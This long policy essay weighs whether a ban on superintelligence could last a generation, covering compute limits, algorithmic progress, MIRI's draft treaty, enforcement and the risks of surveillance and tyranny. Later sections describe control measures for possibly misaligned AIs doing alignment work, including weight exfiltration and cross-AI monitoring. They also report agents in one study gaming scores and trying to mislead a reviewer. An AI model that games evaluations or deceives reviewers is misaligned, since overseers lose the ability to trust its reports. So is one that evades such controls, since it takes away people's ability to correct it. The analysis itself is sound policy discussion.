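If the computation needed to reach a given AI capability falls threefold each year, after ten years it will be smaller by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. At the start of that decade, a chip doing a thousand trillion operations a second would need 32 years to do the work. By the end, the same chip would need less than five hours, and inspectors would have to monitor homes as well as data centres.

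The five operations in the last column are too few to train an AI, since they are only enough to add up six numbers. The trend must therefore stop well before thirty years are up, at least at the sixfold rate. Nobody knows where it will stop, though, and the limit could become useless long before then.

### Why MIRI would restrict research

Governments could lower the limit every year to compensate. Scher and colleagues would allow people to keep up to sixteen top-end chips outside monitored facilities. With a threefold improvement each year, that allowance would have to shrink to a single chip within about two and a half years to give the same protection, and the limit would then have to cover ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anybody could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try. They reluctantly conclude that an agreement has to restrict some AI research as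 well as training.

Steady progress would at least give governments some warning that a fixed limit on compute was weakening, but a single discovery might not. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, about two years' progress at once. Somebody could also find an approach quite unlike current AI that needs far less compute, in which case counting chips would not help.

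The training for the original transformer paper would have fallen well below the draft agreement's limits. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that it took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total, on one machine with eight chips. The agreement would require approval only for training that used at least 250 times as much compute.

Limiting capability instead of compute would in principle avoid the problem, because better methods would let a developer reach the limit sooner but wouldn't raise the capability it allows. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks loss is a useful early warning but a poor limit, because it doesn't measure what the model learns after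 pretraining. 机器之心 compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4.5 and o3. GPT-4.5 had the lower loss, which should make it the stronger model, but it scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index and o3 scored 149. A limit set between their losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Developers could also make a model's loss look worse and lose almost nothing by it.

Kaplan would add tests of the finished model. That could work for companies that let auditors in, but a treaty must also cover undeclared models, which inspectors cannot test. A compute limit has the advantage that inspectors can count chips before anyone uses them.

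### Would progress continue under a ban?

These rates all come from years when companies spent enormous sums on AI and could train whatever they liked. A ban would remove most of the money. It would probably also disperse the researchers, and Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute.

There is also evidence that many improvements make a big difference only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network at a time. It might save 10% of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but make a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that the scale-independent improvements it measured add up to little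 in small runs. This undermines the table above, which assumes that methods help a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP as much as one of 10²⁴ FLOP. Ho and colleagues make the same assumption and say they lack the data to test it.

Barnett catalogued 36 improvements to pretraining that went into two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. About half of the improvements would have been possible under a cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, or with only eight modern chips. A quarter needed almost no compute, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same calculation. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly concludes that limits on hardware might slow progress but could not prevent all of it.

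Barnett's method could underestimate or overestimate how much compute research would need under a cap. Published papers leave out failed experiments and often the large runs that later confirmed an idea, so the true requirements were higher. But researchers with few chips would learn to use less compute. For improvements that needed significant compute, the total required also grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued until 2028, the typical one would take 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as Scher and colleagues would allow for an entire training run. A cap might therefore obstruct future research more than it would have obstructed past research.

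In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) of the AI Futures Project propose a milder restriction. Companies would spend no more than 15% of their compute on making AI more capable, compared with 64% in their example of an unrestricted company. They roughly estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster, by a year. So in their view, a large cut in compute for experiments would produce a useful delay, but one much shorter than a generation.

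The best reason to expect faster progress is that AI has begun to do AI research. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the best rate sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra interprets an outside investigation by the evaluator METR as showing that Anthropic has already passed that threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Scher and colleagues warned in 2025 that a ban should come before AI could substantially automate AI research. After that point, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as the training of new ones. That point has probably passed or soon will, so a ban that let today's models keep running freely might leave many of them able to continue AI research around the clock.

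Small differences in the rate of algorithmic progress become large over a generation. If a ban slowed progress to 20% a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 240 in thirty years, as much as it would in five years if progress were threefold a year. Three discoveries as large as the transformer, one in each decade with no progress in between, would cut it by a factor of about 370. A ban could therefore suppress almost all ordinary research and still lose most of its margin to a few people's discoveries.

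### The chips that accumulate

Better methods make each chip more useful, and during a pause there may also be more chips. Compute overhang is the computing power that accumulates during a pause and would speed up AI progress if the pause ended. In Gan's model, this overhang shortens the response window. The AI Futures Project's plan would deliberately create a very large overhang, and Tom Davidson criticizes the plan for this in the Forethought essay on "dry tinder". He compares it to stopping a fire at the gates of a city and then filling the city with wooden scaffolding to study the fire.

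Under the plan, the United States and China pause improvements in software in about 2030 but keep building data centres. Compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times faster than without the deal, so one that would have taken a year would take two weeks. In 2040 it would be about 600 times faster and take less than a day. Companies would also publish new methods that regulators then forbade them to use, and a defector could put all of them into practice at once.

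How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without the plan. Davidson points out that someone who is 99% confident of extinction anyway has little to lose from a faster intelligence explosion. But for someone who puts the risk at 10%, and thinks a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion, the plan could make things much worse.

The project would build the chips because plenty of compute lets developers use methods that are inefficient but safer, such as very large models that reason in readable text. It would address the danger through mutually assured compute destruction. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless the other kept sending them encrypted permission to continue. If one country caught the other cheating,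 it could cut off the permission and destroy the other's data centres.

Davidson doubts that this would work. Detecting a violation might take days, and by then the explosion might be over. The defector could fly in troops to defend its data centres, or copy its new model elsewhere before they were destroyed. A third power would make enforcement harder. If Europe caught up, China might be able to reach some European data centres that the United States could not, so the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

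Davidson worries most that the victim would choose not to act. Retaliation would destroy both countries' data centres, and to stop the defector from rebuilding, they would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then could make up most of the economy. Retaliation might not help the victim either. Each country would keep a reserve in proportion to its compute before the deal, so China would go from about half as much compute as the United States to a tenth. A Chinese leader who discovered American cheating would have a strong reason to race instead.

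Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm would then lead to an attack that nobody could stop.

Davidson leans towards the opposite plan, in which governments ban new chips and chip factories and let software improve slowly. The main drawback is that developers would no longer have enough compute for safer methods that need a lot of it. Another is that software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. The plan's advantage is that governments could change their minds and build more chips later, whereas they would find it very hard to scrap a trillion-dollar industry once they had it. Davidson is not sure which plan is safer. The choice is easier for restraint meant to last generations, because its supporters do not want capability to grow by either route and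 have little use for the extra chips.

### Dismantling chip production

The most drastic way to remove the overhang is to scrap existing AI chips and the factories that make them. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild the capacity to develop superintelligence. If an agreement collapsed as New START did, governments would have years to negotiate another before anyone could develop it. Rebuilding would also be hard to hide, since it would involve large factories and machines that very few companies know how to make.

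Scher and colleagues nevertheless leave the chips in place, because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI and think inspections would be enough. Dismantling would end most of those benefits. It would also disrupt the supply of processors for phones and ordinary computers, which the most advanced factories also make. Governments would have to be much more frightened than any is now to accept that.

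Dismantling would also make a small secret project more important. Suppose a government had hidden 100,000 chips. If ten million other chips remained under inspection, the hidden ones would be about 1% of the total, and everyone else could use far more computing power to detect the project or defend against whatever it built. If the ten million were gone, the hidden chips would be the largest stock in the world. Inspectors could also miss 100,000 chips more easily than a larger stock. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, already think governments may have to monitor fairly small data centres, because developers are learning to spread one training run across many sites.

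The hidden chips would wear out, and without factories nobody could replace them, so this danger would probably be greatest in the first decade or two. But during that time, better methods would let the same chips do more. If methods improved threefold each year, a stock of chips a thousand times too small to train a dangerous system would be large enough in a little over six years. Governments would therefore still have to restrict research after scrapping the factories, and they would have to restrict it more strictly than before until the last hidden chips failed.

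## What enforcement would involve

Enforcers would need the power to inspect data centres, search for hidden chips and forbid some research. Scher and colleagues describe these powers in more detail than anyone else. Their draft agreement, which MIRI published in November 2025, has fifteen articles, and a commentary compares each one with older treaties and laws. They warn that a precedent shows only that governments can carry out a measure, not that it will work.

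The United States and China would be in charge. They would form an Executive Council that makes decisions by consensus and that other powers could join later. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and keep the rules up to date.

### Training runs

The draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and further training of older models above 10²³. For a new run between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to submit its code, open its data to officials and wait for written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector on site. The inspectors would check that the run used only methods from an approved list. The technical body could halt the run if the model began to show worrying abilities.

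Sixteen H100s, the Nvidia chips the draft uses as its unit, would take about a week to do 10²² operations. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a well-funded university laboratory has a cluster of about that size. Inspectors would therefore deal mainly with universities and companies, and could leave hobbyists alone. The public would give up better general-purpose AI but keep what it has, including the 50 to 100 models already over the limit in mid-2025. Developers could get exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. They would also have to show their code and data to officials from a rival power.

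The closest precedent is a 1974 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. It shows that rivals can agree on a numerical limit. But seismometers in other countries can detect a nuclear test, whereas inspectors have to check a training run from inside the data center.

### Chips

Within 120 days, each country would have to put every cluster of more than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a facility that inspectors can visit. Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres would stay where they are, while smaller owners might have to move their chips into a shared facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues admit that small clusters would take much longer to find:

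| H100s in the cluster | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Target date for finding it | Best clues for foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Satellite images, power use, sales records |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Satellite images, power use, sales records |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Sales records, site visits, whistleblowers |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Sales records, site visits, whistleblowers |
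| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Sales records, whistleblowers |
| 1 | 32 years | Never | None |

Sales records would miss smuggled chips, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Inspectors must also know what the declared chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart favour limiting the connections between them. For example, a block of 128 chips could have fast internal links but only a slow link to the outside. That link could carry a chatbot's answers but would be too slow for a large training run spread over many blocks. Most of the methods they reviewed need years of development. Until better ones exist, inspectors would have to be on site all the time, and any chips they could not check would have to stay switched off.

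The financial cost looks modest. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the AI Futures Project's plan, report that about 99% of the relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion and might add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

This kind of inspection has strong precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites, and American regulators station two inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant. However, inspecting data centres could intrude more on privacy. Officials who check what a data centre is computing might see customers' private conversations or a hospital's records, whereas nuclear inspectors learn nothing about the households that use the electricity.

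Inspectors would also follow each new AI chip from the factory to the data centre. Countries outside the agreement would normally get none, which would give them a reason to join. Western governments ran similar controls on sales to the communist bloc during the Cold War, and the United States has started doing so for AI. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists rules from January 2026 that require chipmakers to verify their customers' identities, certify the physical security of those customers' customers, and have an outside laboratory test the chips. In April a bill to stop chips from being diverted to China was moving through Congress, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Chatham House doubts that export controls alone will stop China from developing advanced AI.

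### Research

The draft restricts research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on training across scattered sites and on better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish work in the prohibited category. Research on narrow applications, such as drug discovery, could continue.

American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to work in restricted fields, track where they work now and place auditors in some organisations. The number of people affected depends on how widely officials look. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, roughly a million work for the main hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

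This part of the agreement restricts freedom the most and has the weakest precedents. Under America's Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen thinks of it. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing the workings of the hydrogen bomb, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such secrecy violates free speech. A gentler precedent is the international centre that, from 1994, paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work.

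Cryptography may be the most relevant precedent because, like AI, it is mathematics and software. The United States treated it as a munition until 1996. By then programmers had spread strong encryption around the world anyway, and the government relaxed its rules. An AI ban would have the advantage of also controlling chips, but an idea for a better training method is as easy to copy as an encryption program.

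### From questions to air strikes

A country that suspected a violation would start by asking for an explanation, and the accused would have five days to provide one. The council could then require closer monitoring, make the offender give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could sabotage the project, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. That member would have to explain its purpose publicly, stop once the threat was gone and take no territory. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

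These measures would also apply to countries that never joined. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article applies "if an armed attack occurs", and building a computer is not obviously an attack. A member could leave after twelve months' notice, but it would first have to destroy its large clusters and chipmaking machines or hand them over. Scher and colleagues found no real precedent for such a strict exit rule, and they acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the NPT.

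The draft is weakest at constraining China and the United States, the two countries that would run it. Inspecting a suspicious site requires the council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it. Each country could still act on what its own intelligence services found without the council's approval. In practice, the two would rely on spying and the threat of sabotage to hold each other to the agreement, and sabotage would carry the dangers of attacking a nuclear power.

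### When a home computer is enough

The powers in the draft would mostly apply to companies, laboratories and governments. Scher and colleagues think these powers would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them now, but warn that advances in AI could change that.

MIRI puts an H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most home computers. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling threefold a year, the 16-chip limit would have to shrink to one ordinary home computer within five years to give the same protection. That shrinkage would take 21 to 28 years if restrictions on research slowed progress to 20% a year, and roughly 80 to 105 years at 5%. These figures assume that home computers get no faster and that methods improve as much for small training runs as for large ones. They suggest that a ban could last a generation without inspectors in people's homes only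 if it suppressed nearly all research progress.

Bostrom has considered what a society would have to do if anyone could build something catastrophic at home. The vulnerable world hypothesis, which he set out in a 2019 paper, holds that some level of technology would almost certainly devastate civilisation unless people changed how the world is governed. The argument for taking it seriously has four premises:

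- People keep inventing things, and cannot uninvent them.
- One of these inventions might let a few people devastate civilisation, which Bostrom defines as at least killing 15% of humanity or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade.
- Among billions of people, some would use it.
- Governments have only a limited ability to stop individuals before they act, and to make other governments cooperate.

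In a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In that case, governments might have tried to ban nuclear physics or get rid of all glass, metal or sources of electric current.

The Next Web (2019) lists Bostrom's four possible remedies: restricting technological development, narrowing the range of human motives, establishing extremely effective preventive policing, and creating effective global governance. Bostrom thinks the first two offer little hope as general solutions, so he concentrates on policing and governance. He describes a world in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive, and if something looks suspicious, an official watches and can send the police. Bostrom calculated that if this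 cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world output.

He offered this as a thought experiment and claimed only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. The objection that very few people want to destroy civilisation is reasonable for homemade bombs but less reassuring for superintelligence, because a well-meaning programmer could cause the same disaster by being wrong about safety. The fourth premise is the weak one for now. Nobody can build frontier AI from household materials, so governments can control the chips and leave most people alone. The argument would apply in full once home computers were powerful enough to build it.

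### Stop science or watch every computer

In a 2023 debate about pausing AI, one participant argued that superintelligence becomes easier to build as science advances, so holding it back would eventually require governments to monitor every person and computer unless they stopped scientific progress in general. The participant thought either outcome would waste most of humanity's potential and favoured a pause of years or decades instead.

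Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett at MIRI) argued in the same debate that a ban lasting more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he was unsure. The human brain runs on about 12 watts, so human-level intelligence doesn't need a data centre. The price of computing had halved every two to three years since 1945, so even if a ban made hardware eleven times as expensive, about a decade of progress would cancel the increase. To stop people improving the algorithms as well, governments would have to police what most people consider free speech.

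Another participant replied that people could keep a ban going by slowing only some branches of science, as long as the technology for monitoring improved faster than the technology for building superintelligence. Scher and colleagues take this approach and would freeze only AI methods and chip design. That eases the dilemma, at least at first, since a biologist could go on working much as before. But freezing chip design would also slow every field that depends on cheaper computing, and the list of restricted subjects could grow. It might eventually include the mapping of brain circuits, if that began to suggest new ways to build AI. Over a century, a ban might have to cover more and more of science to avoid monitoring more people.

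A narrower regime might avoid this. The AI Futures Project's "AI 2040" recommends one that would register chip factories, large buyers and data centres but leave ordinary computers alone. Scott Alexander, defending it in Astral Codex Ten, compares these rules to America's controls on drugs such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies have to register and submit to inspections, and nobody calls the result a police state. Alexander estimates that the rules would raise the regulatory burden on AI chips from about the median for American industries to the 95th percentile. He considers a ban on new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, a real loss of freedom.

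Home computers are not much of a threat yet. By the plan's estimate, training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the world's phones and computers. The largest training run spread over many sites has reached only about 0.1% of frontier scale. Under the plan, if production of consumer hardware were on course to double, which would happen in the mid-2030s at current rates, governments could cap and tax it or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they cannot train AI.

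Many readers who replied to Astral Codex Ten objected to the redesigned chips. Some did not want a manufacturer or government deciding what their own computers could do. Others doubted that such a chip is possible, because graphics and AI both depend on multiplying large grids of numbers. Defenders answered that AI chips are built for much larger grids, so inspectors could identify them by their specifications, and that training on ordinary graphics cards is far more expensive. One critic predicted that manufacturers would design chips just below any limit, that those chips would become the cheapest way to train AI, and that regulators would then widen the rules until they covered nearly every computer.

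The defenders are probably right about the next ten years, and this plan needs no more than that, because it would slow AI down until about 2040 while letting capability rise. The critic's prediction is more likely to hold for restraint that lasts for generations. Such restraint could avoid it only if restrictions on research worked extremely well, if AI turned out to need a lot of compute however clever the methods, or if it were possible to verify, without revealing anything else, that each chip was not training AI. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test a device for this verification, a tamper-resistant processor attached to an AI chip, in under two years. Putting one in every home computer would be a far larger job, and the owner would have every opportunity to take it apart.

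### Could the enforcers become tyrants?

Even a ban enforced without surveillance collars and cameras would give a few officials control over a very valuable resource. The economist Bryan Caplan warned about this kind of arrangement in *The totalitarian threat* (2008). In a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), he gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. He thought turning to world government to prevent global catastrophes might make that worse disaster more likely.

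Caplan's reason, given in an earlier excerpt in Econlib (2005), is that totalitarian states have trouble with succession. To stay in power, they need new leaders who share the founders' beliefs. But they also have to keep up with freer rivals, which exposes those future leaders to ideas that undermine those beliefs. A world government would have no rivals and could shut out such ideas. The Cato Institute adds that people could not escape a bad world government by moving to another country.

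Barnett worries that habits of control could outlast the ban. He points out that East Germans still vote differently from West Germans, decades after reunification. Another participant in the 2023 debate replied that people and states would almost certainly give up the ban before they accepted totalitarian rule. That seems right for a generation that remembers life without the inspectors. People who had grown up with them might object less, especially if the inspectors' powers grew in small steps.

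Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the agreement but think the alternative is more dangerous. They say that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history, with little to stop them from ruling permanently. A ban would give everyone else time to prepare.

This reply is somewhat at odds with MIRI's own view, since MIRI expects a superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone rather than obey anyone. If MIRI is right, a dictator is unlikely to end up with an obedient superintelligence, and the comparison is between the risk of tyranny and the risk of extinction. The reply is more persuasive to people who think alignment will be easy, but they have less reason to want a ban. Another weakness of the reply is that a ban would leave today's AI in place, and a police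 state could already use it to read everyone's messages. Astral Codex Ten describes how OpenAI's staff debated whether to report a user to the police over violent messages, months before that user killed eight people in Canada.

Suppose someone thinks a ban would remove a 10% risk of extinction and considers permanent tyranny equally bad. They should support the ban unless it raises the chance of permanent tyranny by more than ten percentage points, from Caplan's 5% to over 15%. For someone who puts the risk of extinction at 1%, the limit is one point. Nobody can estimate such increases with any precision. Caplan called his figure a hazarded guess, and he made it before AI had made mass surveillance cheap.

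### Limiting the enforcers

The best protection against Caplan's scenario is to avoid a world government. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked the results. The draft by Scher and colleagues also leaves policing to national governments, and it limits the director-general to eight years in office. Countries would still compete in everything else, so the outside pressure Caplan relies on would survive. Because the United States and China would each have a veto, neither could turn the technical body against the other. They could still use it together against everyone else, since the other members could suggest amendments but not vote on them. A larger council would make that harder, but it would also slow decisions in a system meant to respond within days.

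Narrow powers would help too. Inspectors could pass on only information that bears on the agreement, and each country would have to accept at most twenty challenge inspections a year. But the technical body could change the compute limits and the list of restricted research, subject only to a veto by a council member. In an emergency, its director-general could change them alone for thirty days. This flexibility is necessary when a single discovery could make the limits useless, but it could also allow officials to extend rules meant for data centres to home computers. One remedy would be to let officials adjust the limits for large clusters but require every member's legislature to approve any rule that applied to private homes.

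The draft agreement has no expiry date. Members would review it every three years, but the council could loosen it only by consensus, so either the United States or China could keep the ban in force indefinitely, even if every other country believed that the conditions for lifting it had been met. An expiry date would prevent that, but it would also give governments regular opportunities to drop the ban for bad reasons. Governments could instead set an expiry date only for the most intrusive powers, such as interviewing researchers, and leave the limits on training in force. Officials would then have to persuade each new generation that they still needed those powers, and if they failed, the ban would continue with weaker enforcement.

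## Waiting for a mature science of alignment

Most people who want to ban superintelligence want the ban to last only until somebody knows how to build it safely. Barnett and Scher think gaining that knowledge could take decades of dedicated research. The length of the ban would depend on how much knowledge counts as enough, and on whether researchers could gain it while the ban was in force.

### The conditions for lifting a ban

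The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence has two exit conditions. Scher and colleagues suggest four for their draft agreement, though they leave the details open.

| Condition | Source | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad scientific consensus on safety | Statement | Surveys of scientists | Nobody has set a threshold |
| Strong public buy-in | Statement | Polls or referendums | Answers depend on the question |
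| A years-long record of solving alignment problems | Scher and colleagues | Published results | The record would come from weaker systems |
| Consensus that the methods work for superintelligence | Scher and colleagues | Expert review | There is no superintelligence to test them on |
| Strong controls on misuse and proliferation | Scher and colleagues | Inspections and security tests | The controls have to keep working afterwards |
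| A cautious, globally monitored AI project | Scher and colleagues | Inspectors can visit it | Rivals have to share control |

Nobody has the job of deciding whether the Statement's conditions hold. Under the draft agreement, the Executive Council would decide, so the governments of the United States and China would settle a scientific question. Scher and colleagues say world leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power before lifting the ban.

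Given enough trust, governments could plausibly meet the conditions on misuse and a joint project. The condition on public support is further from being met. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports a poll by the Statement's organisers in which 64% agreed with the proposed prohibition and 5% supported the status quo. Opinion would have to change a great deal to count as buy-in, and the Statement does not specify which countries' publics have to agree.

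Scientific consensus may be harder still, because safety researchers disagree so much about their own field. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced researchers to score proposals for safety research. Their preferences between proposals matched only about 53% of the time, little better than chance. After they discussed their disagreements one-on-one, agreement rose to 68% on the judgements they felt strongly about, and to 77% when the study also excluded pairs of proposals with similar scores. These figures may exaggerate the problem, since people probably agree more readily about a finished result than about a proposal. They still suggest that reaching a consensus on superintelligence would take sustained work.

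A record of success is easier to check, but it proves less than one might expect. Researchers with a 26% chance of failing at each alignment problem would still solve ten in a row about one time in twenty. With a 3% chance of failure, they would solve a hundred in a row about as often. These figures apply to the next problem only if it resembles the previous ones, and aligning a superintelligence might not resemble anything researchers had done with weaker systems.

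### Can researchers learn enough from weaker models?

People who doubt that a halt would help often argue that alignment researchers need stronger models to study. Some failures may not exist yet, and researchers cannot learn from a model too weak to plan an escape whether a more capable one would try. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, point out that a fault may be too minor in a weak model for anyone to design a test for it, then become dangerous in a successor. Other faults may appear only after an AI has been working for days. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, people have so far discussed how to align AI smarter than themselves mostly in theory.

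Scher and colleagues agree that the hardest problems will probably appear only in very capable systems, but they draw the opposite conclusion, because humanity might not survive a mistake with such systems. They also note that developers have not solved much easier problems, such as stopping users from tricking frontier models into giving forbidden answers. A halt would therefore leave researchers with plenty to do for years. It is less clear that they would have enough to do for decades, since they might come to understand every existing model very well and still have to guess how the next one would behave.

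Stronger models could also do some of the research themselves. This possibility is the main reason the AI Futures Project prefers to slow AI down rather than stop it.

### Plan A and Plan S

"AI 2040" recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China briefly pause training and set up inspections. They then raise a shared limit on capability until it reaches the level of top experts, and hold it there from 2035 to 2040 while the AIs work on alignment. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he thought alignment was probably solvable, but not in three months.

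The AIs doing this work might themselves be misaligned. Astral Codex Ten explains that the plan therefore relies on control, which means limiting what the AIs can do whether or not anyone can trust them. The AIs run in data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying out their weights would take decades, and guards search people for USB drives. The AIs have to reason in readable text, while AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report suspicious behaviour to human monitors. Researchers also deliberately create some misaligned AIs, under strict isolation, to see what they can do.

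The AIs first work on making AI trustworthy enough to do honest research. They can then put tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment. In the best case, they replace today's systems with a more mathematical kind of AI that people can prove to be aligned, or at least willing to accept correction.

All this has to happen within a decade or two, because the deal might collapse and because each country might have hidden about 1.5% of its compute. The project thinks that much hidden compute could give a country a decisive advantage after more than ten years.

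Under Plan S, governments first halt frontier AI development. In the version the project prefers, they spend several years planning and then resume. One of the scenario's authors would halt development for at least three to five years, then move through the same stages as Plan A much more slowly. Even if the deal were very unlikely to fail, this author would want superintelligence within about 30 to 100 years, because pandemics, nuclear war and secret AI projects would remain dangers. Plan S could therefore last long enough to count as durable restraint, but the project does not intend it to be permanent.

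The project says people should lean towards Plan S if they think the deal is stable and that making AI more capable early on would do little for safety or be too dangerous. It says they should prefer Plan A if they think the deal is unstable and that more capable AI would be helpful and safe. The project itself chooses Plan A, largely because it expects a full shutdown to collapse.

Some invented numbers show how the answers combine. Suppose alignment would take 25 years with today's models but only ten with help from expert-level AIs, and that it would be fatal if the deal broke down before alignment was solved. If the deal has a 3.3% chance of failing each year, the rate for the superpower arms treaties, it has a 43% chance of lasting 25 years and a 71% chance of lasting ten. Plan A is then the better choice unless the expert-level AIs have more than a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe.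 If the deal has only a 0.5% chance of failing each year, Plan A is better only if the AIs' chance of causing a catastrophe is below about 7%. If expert-level AIs would not speed up the research at all, Plan A adds risk with no benefit.

Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that the AIs' help would be worth having. In remarks quoted by thezvi, Soares expects people working with AIs on alignment to "converge on wrong answers". Soares thinks that probably nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would be more likely to push ahead than accept this. Soares still thinks an attempt at Plan A might produce evidence alarming enough to make world leaders switch to Plan S.

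Other critics prefer Plan S because it is simpler. A rule against training new AI is easy to understand, whereas Plan A requires regulators to judge safety cases for years and dozens of companies to apply every safeguard properly. The Plan A author quoted above concedes that the first phase of Plan S would be harder to get wrong. Stopping early also leaves more room for error. In the project's default forecast, superintelligence arrives only two months after AI that outperforms top experts, so if a deal collapsed during Plan A's long pause, there might be hardly any time to negotiate another.

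### What AI can do for alignment so far

Chen and colleagues have tested whether AI can do some of this research. They asked teams of five agents, all running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, to reduce ten known faults in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users rather than telling the truth) and inventing facts. Each agent read earlier research, devised a training method and used it to train a small model for about half an hour on one chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent kept trying for up to 48 hours. The agents could not see the test questions or copy a stronger model's answers. For all ten faults, the best method also improved results on a test the agents had not worked towards, and it still helped when the researchers applied it to larger models.

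Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also proposed methods for seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because they could learn from their failures and submit roughly 150 methods, while the researchers never saw how their ideas had performed. But agents given a human idea to start from did no better or worse, which suggests that they did not much need the guidance.

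One experiment comes closer to what Plan A requires, which is AI helping to align something more capable than itself. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on a safety audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. That is impressive, but the early version had already had some alignment training. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were also almost equally capable, at 156 and 158 on the index Chen and colleagues used, whereas the gap between expert-level AI and superintelligence would be far larger.

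Chen and colleagues also detected cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually the agent had merely resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In eight attempts, an agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported result, but they warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

The more serious limitation is that all ten faults already had good tests, which much of alignment research lacks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes three ways that automating such research could go wrong. The AIs doing the research might sabotage it. They might fail to find a solution, though people would at least know that they had failed. Or, even if the AIs were honest, their results might look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor other AIs noticed,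 leaving people confident that a dangerous system was safe. Such errors could satisfy every scientific exit condition in the table.

AI does not yet seem good enough at judging research to prevent this. In August 2026, Baig and colleagues tested how often AI models agreed with experienced researchers about which of two safety proposals was better. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, while they estimated that other researchers would agree 77% of the time. The test had only 92 pairs, so the margin of error is about ten points and the model may have done barely better than guessing. They think future models could close the gap.

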